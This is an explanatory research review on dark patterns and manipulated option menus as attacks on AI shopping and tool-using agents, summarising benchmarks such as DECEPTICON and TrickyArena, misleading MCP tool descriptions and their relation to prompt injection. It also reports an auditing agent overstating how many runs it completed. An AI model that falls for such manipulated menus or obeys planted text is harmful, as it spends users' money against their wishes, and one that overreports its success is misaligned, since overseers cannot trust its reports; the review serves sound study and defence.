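# Manipulated option menus as an attack on AI agents

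## How an AI agent chooses from a menu, and who can alter it

A manipulated option menu is a set of choices that someone has arranged so that an AI agent choosing from it acts against its user's wishes. Here, an AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it click, type, buy or call a tool to finish a task. The option menu is everything the agent can choose from at one step, such as links and buttons on a page, products in a list, boxes in a form, or the tools it may call. Shops, advertisers and software publishers usually write these menus, and their interests often differ from the user's.

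More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, in its first six weeks, and shopping was its most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reporting on Meta's October earnings call). On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its rival Dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases, to $20-a-month subscribers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

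A user asks an agent to buy a bouquet for under $30, and on the shop's page a box for premium shipping is already ticked. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) use this example in *DECEPTICON* to explain how they built their 700 test tasks. Each task pairs a request with a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives or pressures users into a choice that serves the designer.

### Observing, planning and acting

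In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers, documentation and available source code of popular academic and commercial web agents and found that they share a three-step cycle. In the observation step, the agent's software takes a screenshot, copies the page's code, or both, and trims the result to what the model needs. In the planning step, the software puts the trimmed page, the user's request and instructions for formatting the answer into a prompt, and the language model replies with the next action. In the action step, a browser-automation program such as Playwright or Selenium performs the click, scroll, keystroke or page change that the model named. The cycle repeats on the resulting page until the model concludes, during planning, that the user's request has been fulfilled.

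Buying the bouquet might take seven or eight rounds: search for bouquets, sort by price, open one, add it to the cart, go to the checkout, fill in the address, place the order. In each round, the model chooses from a menu based on what the software shows at that moment and the record of earlier steps.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, describe this cycle in symbols. At step *t* the site is in a state *s*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ, and the site moves to a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *T* is the set of rules for how the site responds to actions. The agent knows its goal, its past actions and *o*ₜ. It does not know *T*, much of which runs on the site's servers, and it knows only the part of *s*ₜ that *o*ₜ includes. Most manipulated menus exploit this incomplete knowledge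 of the site's state and rules.

### The forms in which an agent sees a page

The simplest form of menu is a screenshot. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a model that inspects the screenshot and returns actions for the developer's code to execute. The guide also advises developers to treat page content as untrusted input. Some of these agents respond with the coordinates of a spot on the screen, which can be wrong even without an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, the company's system shrinks oversized images, so the model may pick a spot on a degraded copy while the developer's software expects coordinates for the original.

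Some agents add a numbered mark to each element in the screenshot, and the model chooses an element by giving its number. A captioning model or a program that reads the page's code identifies the elements to mark. Agents may also receive the HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page, usually in compressed form. Many also read the accessibility tree, a simplified text outline of the page that browsers generate for assistive software. The agents that Shi and colleagues tested received both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and named their chosen element by its identifier in the tree.

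These forms do not carry the same information. In one scenario from Shi and colleagues, the link that the agent should follow next leads to a different page or domain. The screenshot looks the same as before, but the accessibility tree exposes the change. A difference in colour or size between two buttons is plain in the screenshot but mostly absent from the tree. The ticked shipping box can appear in both. A screenshot shows the tick as a few dark pixels if the box is in the visible part of the page, and a well-built accessibility tree lists the box as a checkbox with its state. Even when the agent can read that the box is ticked, it still has to recognise that this matters.

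### Choosing from a list of tools

An agent may also choose from a list of tools, which are small programs that look up the weather, search a database or send an order. Unlike a web page, this menu consists of text alone. OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developer guide, describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request together with a list of tools. The model replies with a call, which contains the name of one tool and the inputs for it. The application runs the tool's code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or another call. For example, a model that has to report the weather in Paris returns the name of the weather tool and the word "Paris" without handling the program that fetches the temperature.

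Each entry in the list holds a tool's name, a description of when and how to use it, and a specification of its inputs. OpenAI's system inserts these entries into the system message, the part of the prompt that normally carries the developer's standing instructions. If a developer passes along a tool that someone else published, the publisher's description ends up there too. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn and provides a search function for larger collections. With that function, according to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model at first sees only the name and description of each searchable entry, and a single entry may cover a whole group of tools. The model can therefore pass over a tool based on a line or two of text, before it has seen the tool's details.

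Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools on outside servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers this, has the agent's software request a list of tools from the server. The server returns the list, the model selects a tool, and the software sends the call. WebMCP applies the same idea to ordinary web pages. Three provisions matter for manipulation. A server may change its list over time, so the current menu may differ from the one a user approved. Tool names need to be distinctive only within one server, and the standard warns against relying on server names to tell two tools apart, since two servers may also share a name. Finally, the standard says that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call, which in such documents is a strong recommendation but not a requirement.

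### Labels and consequences

Pages and tool lists both consist of options, each with a label and a consequence. The label is everything the agent can observe about an option before taking it, such as the words on a button, the price beside a product, or the description of a tool. The agent uses the label to choose. The consequence is what actually happens after the agent takes the option, and it affects the user.

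Suppose an agent is asked to buy a bouquet that costs $27. Standard shipping is free, but the box for premium shipping, which costs $12, is already ticked. Once the agent has found the right flowers and filled in the address, the obvious next step is to press "Place order", which would charge the user $39. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) call an action "task-valid" if it is consistent with completing the request, and call its consequence "unauthorized" if it includes an outcome that the request does not support. A task-valid action can have an unauthorized consequence because of the web state, the conditions in force when the agent acts, such as the contents of the cart or the boxes already ticked. To do the errand properly, the agent has to recognize that pressing the button would also buy premium shipping, clear the box, check the total and only then order.

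A simple score can hide this failure. Cuvin and colleagues count a run as successful if the agent reaches the end state the user specified, regardless of extra items, and record separately whether the dark pattern worked. The $39 bouquet therefore counts as a success for both the user and the dark pattern. For this reason, Yang and colleagues use safe task completion as their main measure, which requires the agent to finish the task without any deceptive outcome.

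A tool's label can completely misdescribe what the tool does, because the same publisher writes the description and runs the code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers label their tools' behaviour, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy some. The project notes in a blog post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. While the project was drafting the feature, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how the agent's software could use a label it could not trust. As a compromise, the project defined every such label as a hint, which the agent's software must distrust unless the server is trustworthy.

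An author who wants to steer the agent can manipulate the menu's presentation, the truth of its statements, the web state, or where a click leads. Presentation covers wording, order, size and colour. In this kind of manipulation, the labels are accurate and the consequences match them, but one option is easier to find or to misread. Ersoy and colleagues describe a pop-up with a large blue button that starts a free trial, which later becomes a paid one, and a small "x" that closes the window. Awkward wording can also steer the agent. Cuvin and colleagues quote a run in which the agent met a double-negative question about sharing personal data. The agent recognised the question as a deceptive pattern and reasoned through the negatives, but still gave the answer that permitted the sharing.

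False statements change what the agent believes about the options. The florist's page might claim that only premium shipping arrives before the weekend when standard shipping does too. Invented viewer counts, fabricated testimonials and fictitious earlier prices work the same way. One agent in the DECEPTICON tests preferred an air fryer because the page showed its price as reduced from $1,669.99 to $882.90, although the rival product also cost $882.90.

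A shop can use a web page's preset state to influence an agent without stating anything false. It can tick a box or add a warranty to the cart in advance, so the agent accepts that choice by continuing. The label "Place order" is true but incomplete, because it doesn't mention what the shop preselected.

Finally, a click can land on something other than what the agent sees or intends, as with clickjacking or the redirected link of Shi and colleagues. This is the hardest case for an agent that chooses with care, because reading the visible label carefully cannot help. A redirect may show up in the accessibility tree, but the agent can't observe what a server does after receiving the click until the next page loads, and sometimes not even then.

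### Who writes to the menu

Ersoy and colleagues name website owners and advertisers as the parties who put dark patterns on a page. The group is larger if it includes everyone whose words or code reach the menu.

| Party | What it writes | Means within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | The whole page, the preset choices and the code behind the buttons | All four |
| Seller on a marketplace | Title, pictures, description and price of its own products | Presentation and false statements |
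| Advertiser | Banners, pop-ups and sponsored entries | Presentation, false statements, and the destination of its own links |
| Reviewer | Ratings and review text | False statements |
| Tool publisher | Name, description and behavioural labels of a tool, and its code | All four, for its own tool |
| Outside intruder | Whatever part of a site, account or tool it has broken into | Those of the party it has displaced |

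The table describes typical arrangements, and a particular site may grant more or less control. For instance, some marketplaces let sellers preset product options. But a site owner can always tick a shipping checkbox, which a reviewer can hardly ever do.

A site's owner and an intruder also have different motives. A florist that earns money on premium shipping wants the order to go through. Cuvin and colleagues therefore design their tests so that an agent can complete the user's task and avoid the dark pattern, since a design that blocked the purchase would undermine the shop's own business. The user of such a site tends to get the flowers, along with a charge that is easy to overlook. An intruder has no stake in the sale and may not care whether the task succeeds.

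The Model Context Protocol project points out that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, which puts one publisher's text beside that of unrelated publishers. The risk therefore depends on the whole session and cannot be judged from any one server. The company that runs the agent also has an interest in the menu. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov says delegated shopping gives Meta more influence over which sellers its users discover.

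### Prompt injection, advertising, nudges and poor design

The attack most similar to a manipulated menu is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because language models follow instructions they find in content and, in the judgement of the Model Context Protocol project, cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. An agent given a manipulated menu is still trying to serve its user but chooses badly, so a filter that removed every planted instruction from the florist's page would leave the shipping box ticked.

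A button whose label reads like an order can belong to a manipulated menu or a prompt injection, depending on how the agent interprets the words. One DECEPTICON task asks for the best air fryer and interrupts the agent with a pop-up saying that Air Fryer B will soon be gone, above a button marked "SECURE IT NOW!". Cuvin and colleagues compared two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. With a small allowance for reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing", closed it and chose another product. With a much larger allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled the phrase as a possible clue that the product was worthwhile and chose Air Fryer B. This was a manipulated menu because the model took the words as evidence about the product. If it had pressed the button because it read the words as a command from its user, the same pop-up would have been a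 prompt injection. An experiment that records only clicks cannot separate the two. The two attacks may also exploit the same tendency, since Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents are vulnerable to several dark patterns because they are strongly inclined to follow instructions.

Tool descriptions are even harder to classify, because developers are supposed to use them to tell the model when to use the tool, so even an honest description is partly an instruction. A sensible test is whether the text is only about its own option. A description that exaggerates what its tool can do, so that the model prefers it to a better tool, manipulates the menu. A description that tells the agent to do something unrelated to choosing or using the tool is prompt injection, whichever field it appears in.

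Honest advertising falls outside the definition. Cuvin and colleagues write that advertising tries to motivate a purchase, but law and convention bar it from deceptive tactics. If a banner truthfully offers roses for $45 and an agent with a $30 budget buys them, the agent has made a mistake, but the menu wasn't manipulated. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that shifts choices without removing options or changing their cost, and it need not deceive. A florist can nudge by listing either its cheapest or its most expensive bouquet first, but the nudge becomes a manipulated menu if the florist lists the most expensive first to make agents overspend.

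Much then depends on intent, which outsiders seldom know. Cuvin and colleagues define a dark pattern as deliberate and class an accidental nuisance as poor design. The florist's web developer may have ticked the premium box during testing and forgotten about it. Intent matters if a regulator wants to assign blame, but the user has lost $12 either way. Yang and colleagues' test seems more useful for protecting an agent, because it depends only on whether the outcome goes beyond the request. The same reasoning covers dark patterns that designers made for human shoppers and that now also work on agents.

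Some menus contain no good option. In another scenario from Shi and colleagues, the total at the checkout rises to 120% of the correct amount, and the agent has no box to untick. Yang and colleagues note that the benchmark's reference answers give no safe way to complete this purchase. The only right choice is to stop, which the page does not list as an option.

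## Surveys of websites and experiments on people

The study of dark patterns began with human users. The designer Harry Brignull registered a website in 2010 to draw attention to deceptive design, according to *Theorizing Deception* (2024), a review of theory in the field. He used "dark patterns" to mean tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they did not mean to, and took his examples from shopping and travel sites. Many researchers, including Brignull, now prefer "deceptive design" because it is more accurate and does not equate darkness with badness. Most studies of agents still use "dark patterns".

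In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) sorted the dark patterns they found on shopping websites into seven categories. Some later schemes merge the scarcity category with a similar one, which leaves six.

| Category | What the designer does | Example | Instances found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Adds a product or cost without consent, or reveals it late | Putting a bouquet in the cart at Avas Flowers also adds a greeting card | 26 |
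| Urgency | Attaches a deadline to an offer | A timer counts down to the end of a discount | 481 |
| Misdirection | Steers through wording, looks or preselection | The wording of the "No thanks" button shames anyone who refuses | 270 |
| Social proof | Points to what other customers do | A message gives the number of recent buyers | 325 |
| Scarcity | Presents a product as nearly sold out | A label reads "only 2 left" | 679 |
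| Obstruction | Makes an unwelcome choice laborious | Joining a subscription is easy and cancelling it is hard | 31 |
| Forced action | Demands something extra before the task can continue | A shopper has to create an account to finish a purchase | 6 |

Regulators and academics had written many such lists. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged ten of them into one scheme with three levels and 64 types. The top level has five strategies: sneaking, obstruction, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, uses these five. Urgency, scarcity and social proof fall under social engineering, which exploits biases and social norms. Most of what Mathur and colleagues call misdirection falls under interface interference.

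### How common dark patterns are

Mathur and colleagues built a crawler that imitated a shopper. It found product pages, chose a size or colour if needed, added the product to the cart and went to the checkout, saving the text displayed along the way. It covered 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language shops and collected about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates, used software to group similar pieces into 10,277 clusters, and read the promising ones. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the shops (11.1%), and popular shops were more likely to have them.

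Some of these messages may have been true, since a shop might really have only two vases left. To find the false ones, the crawler rechecked changeable messages every four hours for five days. This and other checks found 234 deceptive instances on 183 shops. The team also identified 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns.

Checks by regulators have produced much higher figures. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reports on a check of 399 online shops by the authorities of 23 member states, Norway and Iceland. They looked for only three practices and found at least one in 148 shops (37%). Seventy shops hid important information such as delivery costs or a cheaper option, 54 used design or wording to steer customers, and 42 ran fake countdown timers.

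In early 2024, officials from 27 consumer authorities examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. Nearly 76% had at least one possible dark pattern and nearly 67% had several, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2024). The authorities did not report whether any of the practices broke the law. The National Law Review's *We Don’t Use Dark Patterns!?* reports that a parallel check of privacy practices flagged 97% of 1,010 sites and apps.

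Much of the spread between 11% and 97% comes from what the researchers chose to examine. Subscription services can hide renewals and obstruct cancellations, and the most common fault in the 2024 consumer check was that customers could not switch off automatic renewal. Shops that sell only one-off purchases have no renewals to switch off. Dark patterns are even more common in consent pop-ups, which ask visitors to accept tracking. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the European Union's data protection law (GDPR), describes a manual inspection of 300 news websites that found dark patterns in the consent notices of 297.

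The search method also affects how many cases a survey finds. Mathur and colleagues analysed only text, so they missed most tricks that used colour, size or position, and recorded just 25 cases of visual interference. In a trial on 100 product pages, their crawler reached the checkout on 66. Hidden costs appear at the end of the checkout, which may be why the whole crawl found only five cases, including a $2.99 "Care & Handling" charge at the flower shop ProFlowers. Mathur and colleagues therefore call their 11.1% figure a lower bound. A human official notices far more, but also has more scope to class an ordinary sales technique as suspect.

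Sources classify even a pre-ticked box differently. Mathur and colleagues count it as sneaking when it adds a product to the cart, and as misdirection when it selects a more expensive version. The FTC lists preselection under interface interference, and Cuvin and colleagues put preselected premium options under forced action. Two studies can therefore report opposite results for "sneaking" when they tested different designs.

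These surveys count sites with at least one instance of manipulation, so a site with one misleading banner counts as much as a site that manipulates users at every step. They therefore don't measure how likely an agent is to encounter a manipulated menu on a given task. They do show that a shopping agent will encounter such menus even when no one has set out to attack it.

### What the designs do to people

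In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested whether such designs work. They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a dubious identity-theft protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version recommended acceptance and replaced the plain refusal with "other options", which led to further screens. The aggressive version added information pages that people could not skip immediately and a confusingly worded last question. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged nobody and told everyone the truth afterwards.

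In the control group 11.3% accepted, compared with 25.8% with the mild design and 41.9% with the aggressive one. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design. The aggressive design made many people angry, while the mild one caused no comparable backlash. A business that wants repeat customers therefore has good reason to prefer mild manipulation, which is probably also what its customers' agents will mostly encounter.

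A second experiment by the same authors tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while loaded language and false scarcity were less so. The successful techniques make the right choice hard to find or understand, and need not arouse emotion. Sin, Harris and colleagues later found in *Dark patterns in online shopping* that every dark pattern they tested increased impulsive purchasing relative to a control. Their shop was hypothetical and sold a single product, so the result is weaker evidence of what people do with their own money.

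*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) studied consent pop-ups, first on websites and then on people. The researchers collected the five leading suppliers' designs from 680 popular British sites. Of these sites, 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance, and only 12.6% made rejecting all tracking as easy as accepting it. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions that the researchers drew from European law: consent by a clear act, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes.

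For the experiment, 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into the websites they normally visited. Each person saw eight designs four times each, in varying order, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across designs. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The size of this effect is uncertain because so few people took part, and for one style of pop-up the 95% confidence interval ran from about 15 to 29 points. Showing detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page did not affect the consent rate, but people ignored the non-blocking kind far more often.

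The participants seldom looked for a better option. In 93.1% of cases they did not go beyond the first page of the pop-up, and some later complained that it had forced them to accept, although the option to refuse was one click away. Most participants were young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list used by the researchers, who regard the result as a best case because such people should understand pop-ups better than the average user.

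The largest reported effect concerns preselection. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested consent notices in experiments with more than 80,000 website visitors. According to Nouwens and colleagues' summary, acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were ticked in advance. The tactic is the same as the florist's preselected shipping box, though a visitor who wants to read an article has less reason to notice a tracking box than a shopper has to check a bill.

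### Human weaknesses and their counterparts in a model

Psychologists explain these effects by biases, meaning regular departures from rational choice, and Mathur and colleagues match each type of dark pattern to the biases it exploits, if any. The default effect is people's tendency to stay with a preset option out of inertia. People also value things more when they are scarce or when others seem to want them. A shopper who has already typed in an address and card number may accept a surprise fee to avoid wasting that effort, which is an instance of the sunk cost fallacy. Cuvin and colleagues say that sneaking relies on people's limited attention. Some people in the consent experiment accepted tracking out of impatience, just to get rid of the window.

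Several of these have no obvious counterpart in a language model. A model does not grow tired of pop-ups, feel ashamed to press "No thanks", or have other things to do with its time. Clearing a ticked box takes it one more round of observing, planning and acting. It does not regret wasted effort if it abandons an order at the checkout, although the record of its earlier steps may still make placing the order look like the natural next step.

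Limited attention has a rough equivalent in AI agents. The agent's software can remove a fee from the model's input when it trims a page or shortens the record of earlier ones. Scarcity and social proof have less clear equivalents. A model can treat "only 2 left" as evidence that a product is good, even though it has no fear of missing out, as happened with an air fryer in one run of the DECEPTICON tests.

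An agent and a person may also make the same mistake for different reasons. A person might leave the shipping box ticked because unticking it takes effort, while an agent might leave it ticked because the request did not mention shipping. The size of an effect in people is therefore a poor guide to its size in agents, and a remedy for human inertia, such as a waiting period before payment, might not help a model. Hidden information and trick questions seem most likely to affect agents too, since they deprive people and agents alike of facts.

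### Whether an agent can recognise a dark pattern

An agent that can recognize a dark pattern has a chance of avoiding it. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested how well LLM-driven agents recognize dark patterns on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law requires these companies to let people request the data held about them. The researchers examined the steps for making such a request but did not submit any.

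The researchers first labeled 100 of the sites by hand to establish the right answers. This was difficult even for people because, for example, an identity check may protect the customer from fraud or may exist to put the customer off. Two annotators' agreement on the first 20 sites, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.74 on the next 20, after they discussed their differences. The researchers kept the eight patterns that occurred often enough to score.

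An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 then followed the same steps on the same 100 sites. Given only definitions of the eight patterns, it was right about whether a pattern was present 70.8% of the time. It found 60% of the patterns present, and 61% of its reports were right. The researchers then told it to act as an auditor, gave it worked examples and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose to 86.7%, and 88% of its reports were right, but it found only 74% of the patterns. Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, which mainly reduced false alarms. Sun and colleagues derived many of the examples from the same 100 sites, so the agent might do somewhat worse on unfamiliar sites.

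Results varied greatly by pattern. The agent found every case in which a distracting element visually competed with the one the user needed, and 91% of the cases with needless extra steps. It found only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, such as a link disguised as ordinary text or an instruction inside a section that opens on a click. It also missed 29% of contradictions between statements, which were often on different pages. The researchers suspect that the agent loses details from earlier pages as its record grows. These results suggest that an agent should recognise a ticked box in plain view fairly easily but have more trouble with a delivery charge that contradicts a promise made four pages earlier.

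These scores cover only the runs that the agent completed, and it overestimated how many it had completed. It reported success on 95% of the 100 sites, but the rate was 87% under a stricter check. On the other 356 sites, the figures were 89% and 79%. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents for a first pass, at about $0.52 per site, and having people decide the borderline cases.

A shopping agent has a harder task than the auditing agent, which had a list of patterns to look for and nothing else to do. An agent buying flowers has to notice the trick unprompted and then act on what it noticed. An agent can notice a trick and still fail to act on it, as with the double-negative question in the DECEPTICON tests.

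## Controlled tests of agents on deceptive pages and forms

Researchers test how a shopping agent responds to manipulation by giving it an ordinary task on a page they control and comparing its behavior when a dark pattern is present and when it is absent.

In an early test in 2024, Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang showed agents pop-ups designed specifically to attract agents. The agents often clicked these pop-ups, which people usually ignore, according to Cuvin and colleagues, whose team also included Yang. Later studies have mostly used designs aimed at human shoppers, which agents are far more likely to encounter during ordinary tasks.

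### One dark pattern at a time

Cuvin and colleagues placed 600 of their 700 DECEPTICON tasks on invented websites and 100 on archived copies of real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the invented shops, booking sites and information pages, then added one dark pattern per task, working from published descriptions and images. People reviewed 1,990 candidates and kept the 600 in which the pattern worked, the task could be completed and the design did not duplicate another. Each of the 600 also has a version without the dark pattern.

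The researchers tested six agents, each a language model paired with browsing software, and gave each agent ten attempts at every task, with at most 15 steps per attempt. On pages without a dark pattern, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never produced the outcome the dark pattern was designed to cause. With the pattern present, that outcome occurred in 71% of runs on average, ranging from 59.6% for the most resistant agent, which ran OpenAI's o3 in Browser Use, to 78.5% for the least resistant, which ran GPT-4o. Task completion fell to between 19.6% and 36.5%.

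For most of the agents, the two rates add up to almost 100%. This suggests that the agent usually did either the errand or what the designer wanted, and that few runs counted as a success for both the user and the shop, as the $39 bouquet does.

Results varied by category. The table shows how often the dark pattern worked, with the lowest and highest rates among the six agents, and the rates for people who did the same tasks.

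| Category | Agents, invented sites | People, invented sites | People, real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 86–100% | 44% | 47% |
| Social proof | 60–94% | 18% | 20% |
| Urgency | 50–88% | 23% | 14% |
| Sneaking | 50–86% | 55% | 31% |
| Forced action | 46–72% | 34% | 46% |
| Misdirection | 47–66% | 23% | 35% |

Obstruction worked almost every time. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that agents cope badly when a page adds a disruptive step to a route that had worked before.

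The agents also seem to pay little attention to a site's web address. A side test with the open model GLM-4.5V changed only the address in the prompt. The dark pattern worked in 66.7% of runs when the address was innocuous, and in 65.0% when it openly described the site as evil and out to trick the visitor.

Ersoy and colleagues built a smaller test, TrickyArena, by hand. It consists of a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns the researchers can switch on or off. They chose the patterns from collections of recorded examples, keeping those that related to one of their tasks and had a measurable goal. Their software logged every click, scroll and keystroke, and a set of rules decided the outcome. For example, a warranty the shop had added to the cart counted against the agent only if the agent left it there and pressed the checkout button. The researchers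 checked the rules against screen recordings.

One study ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, through 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each. The dark pattern worked in 41.1% of runs on average, but the rate varied greatly between agents.

| Agent | Dark pattern worked | Task done, pattern avoided | Task failed, pattern avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
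| Browser Use | 69.3% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| DoBrowser | 46.2% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 31.4% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 12.1% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

The rate of safe task completion, in the middle column, hardly varies. Each agent completed roughly one task in six safely. The agents with low rates in the first column mostly got them by failing the task. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which the three weakest agents had failed the task without falling into the trap. In most of them, the agent had either got stuck at an obstacle or given up before it reached the page with the trap. Agents less often avoided the trap deliberately.

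### Why one average is 41% and the other 71%

Much of the gap between the TrickyArena and DECEPTICON averages comes from the choice of agents. Dark patterns in TrickyArena worked on Skyvern and Browser Use about 70% of the time, close to the DECEPTICON average, but three weak agents pulled the TrickyArena average down. Some agents also had lower rates on DECEPTICON. When Cuvin and colleagues gave 60 of its tasks to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own 2025 computer-use agents, the dark pattern worked in only 46.6% and 41.7% of runs, respectively. These agents failed outright in another 27.6% and 38.3% of runs, so part of their apparent resistance may also come from failing the tasks.

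Task selection matters for the same reason. An agent that can finish nearly every task without dark patterns, as in DECEPTICON, will nearly always reach the dark pattern when one is added. On TrickyArena, by contrast, the best of the six agents completed only 76.3% of the tasks without dark patterns, and two completed 30.8%.

The deceptive patterns in DECEPTICON and TrickyArena also differ. Obstruction and social proof, the two categories that worked best on agents, make up 190 of DECEPTICON's 600 invented tasks. TrickyArena uses 14 designs, so one unusually weak or strong design affects the average more. Sneaking worked in 33.9% of the relevant TrickyArena runs, compared with at least 50% for each of the six agents in the main DECEPTICON test.

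The effect of step limits is harder to judge because neither DECEPTICON nor TrickyArena varied its limit. DECEPTICON stops an agent after 15 steps, while TrickyArena's software waits for the agent to stop or for a time limit to pass. Removing an unwanted item takes extra steps, so a tight limit may penalise a careful agent, but it can also end a run before the agent falls for a trick.

The two studies also differ in what they count as a success for the dark pattern. TrickyArena counts a click on "Accept All Cookies", even though the user said nothing about cookies, and Ersoy and colleagues acknowledge that some users would be comfortable accepting some of them. Cuvin and colleagues tried to choose outcomes that clearly conflict with what a user would want, such as a vase the user did not order. Neither study's average estimates how often an agent would fail its user on the open web, because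 every test page contained a dark pattern.

### People and agents on the same pages

To see whether people do better than agents, Cuvin and colleagues recruited 200 participants through the research platform Prolific. They gave the participants the same instructions and interface as the agents and did not tell them about dark patterns. In 600 attempts on the invented sites, the dark pattern worked 31.0% of the time, and the participants completed 81.0% of the tasks.

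The researchers ran only one round of their task-making procedure to avoid biasing this comparison against agents. The procedure has an agent attempt each new task and uses the result to make the dark pattern harder in the next round. Many rounds would select designs that defeat agents in particular, which would make people look better by comparison. With only one round, the agent's attempt mainly served to check that the task was solvable.

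The 100 tasks on real websites offer an independent check, because human designers had made those dark patterns for human visitors. Human participants fell for them in 33.4% of 1,000 attempts, compared with 55.0% to 71.4% for the agents. This gap is slightly narrower but still wide. The researchers used a language model to find candidate pages, which probably favoured tricks that a model can recognise and so helped the agents.

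People's advantage over the agents varied with the type of manipulation. On the invented sites, sneaking worked in 55% of human attempts, compared with 50% for the agent that ran o3. A person in a hurry can miss a ticked box as easily as a model can. The gap was widest for social proof, which worked on people 18% of the time and on five of the six agents at least 87% of the time.

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found a much closer match between people and agents. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live shopping, travel, food and media sites while a visitor was using them, and wrote 313 tasks in which the visitor would encounter those patterns. Five agents and 29 people took part, and 25 of the people thought the dark patterns came from the websites themselves. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than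 half the time, but avoided shaming, false social proof, forced action and misleading visual emphasis at least 85% of the time.

The two studies agree on sneaking and preselection but disagree on social proof, perhaps because of what the false claims of popularity were promoting. In Guo and colleagues' example, the claim promotes a free trial that the user never requested, beside a button that reads "No, thanks". An agent can decline without considering whether the claim is true. When a user asks for the best product in a list, however, other customers' opinions are relevant evidence, and an agent that believes an invented review will choose the wrong product while trying to do its job. False claims therefore seem most dangerous when they are relevant to the choice that the user has delegated.

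### Combined and redrawn patterns

Real pages often contain more than one dark pattern. Ersoy and colleagues tested agents in 57 scenarios with two patterns at once, 18 with three and 4 with four. As the number of patterns rose, agents completed fewer tasks and became more likely to fall for at least one pattern.

Some patterns that never worked alone did work when combined with others. Skyvern, for example, avoided a shaming pop-up on the health portal when it was the only obstacle, but when the page also had another pop-up and a blocking window, it fell for all three. On the news site, Browser Use ignored a political advertisement that appeared alone but clicked the donate button when the task also included three blocking windows.

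In the recording of the second case, Browser Use opened several windows at once and kept clicking buttons behind them, including the donation button. A person could hardly have made this mistake, but Browser Use could press the covered buttons because it was working from the page's code without screenshots. The researchers suspect either that the software had trimmed the open windows from the model's input or that the extra code confused the model.

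They examined only these two cases closely, and some of the reported increases look larger than they are because any rise from zero is large in relative terms. An agent that faces more patterns also has more chances to fail, even if the patterns do not reinforce one another. Yang and colleagues later ran a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, on TrickyArena without any defence. A single pattern worked in 29.5% of runs. In runs with several patterns, at least one worked 54.4% of the time. If patterns with that 29.5% success rate acted independently, at least one would work in about 50% of runs with two patterns and about 65% of runs with three. The combined figure therefore gives little reason to think that the patterns strengthened each other for this model.

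Changing how a dark pattern looks can make it less effective. Ersoy and colleagues took a pop-up that offers a premium subscription and made eight variants, changing its code, its appearance or both. One variant replaced the text on the buttons with pictures of the same text. Three of the six agents always failed the task without falling for the trap, both with the original pop-up and with the variants. The other three completed fewer tasks with the variants, and none fell for the trap more often than before. DoBrowser stopped falling for the trap when only the appearance changed, but it also stopped completing the task.

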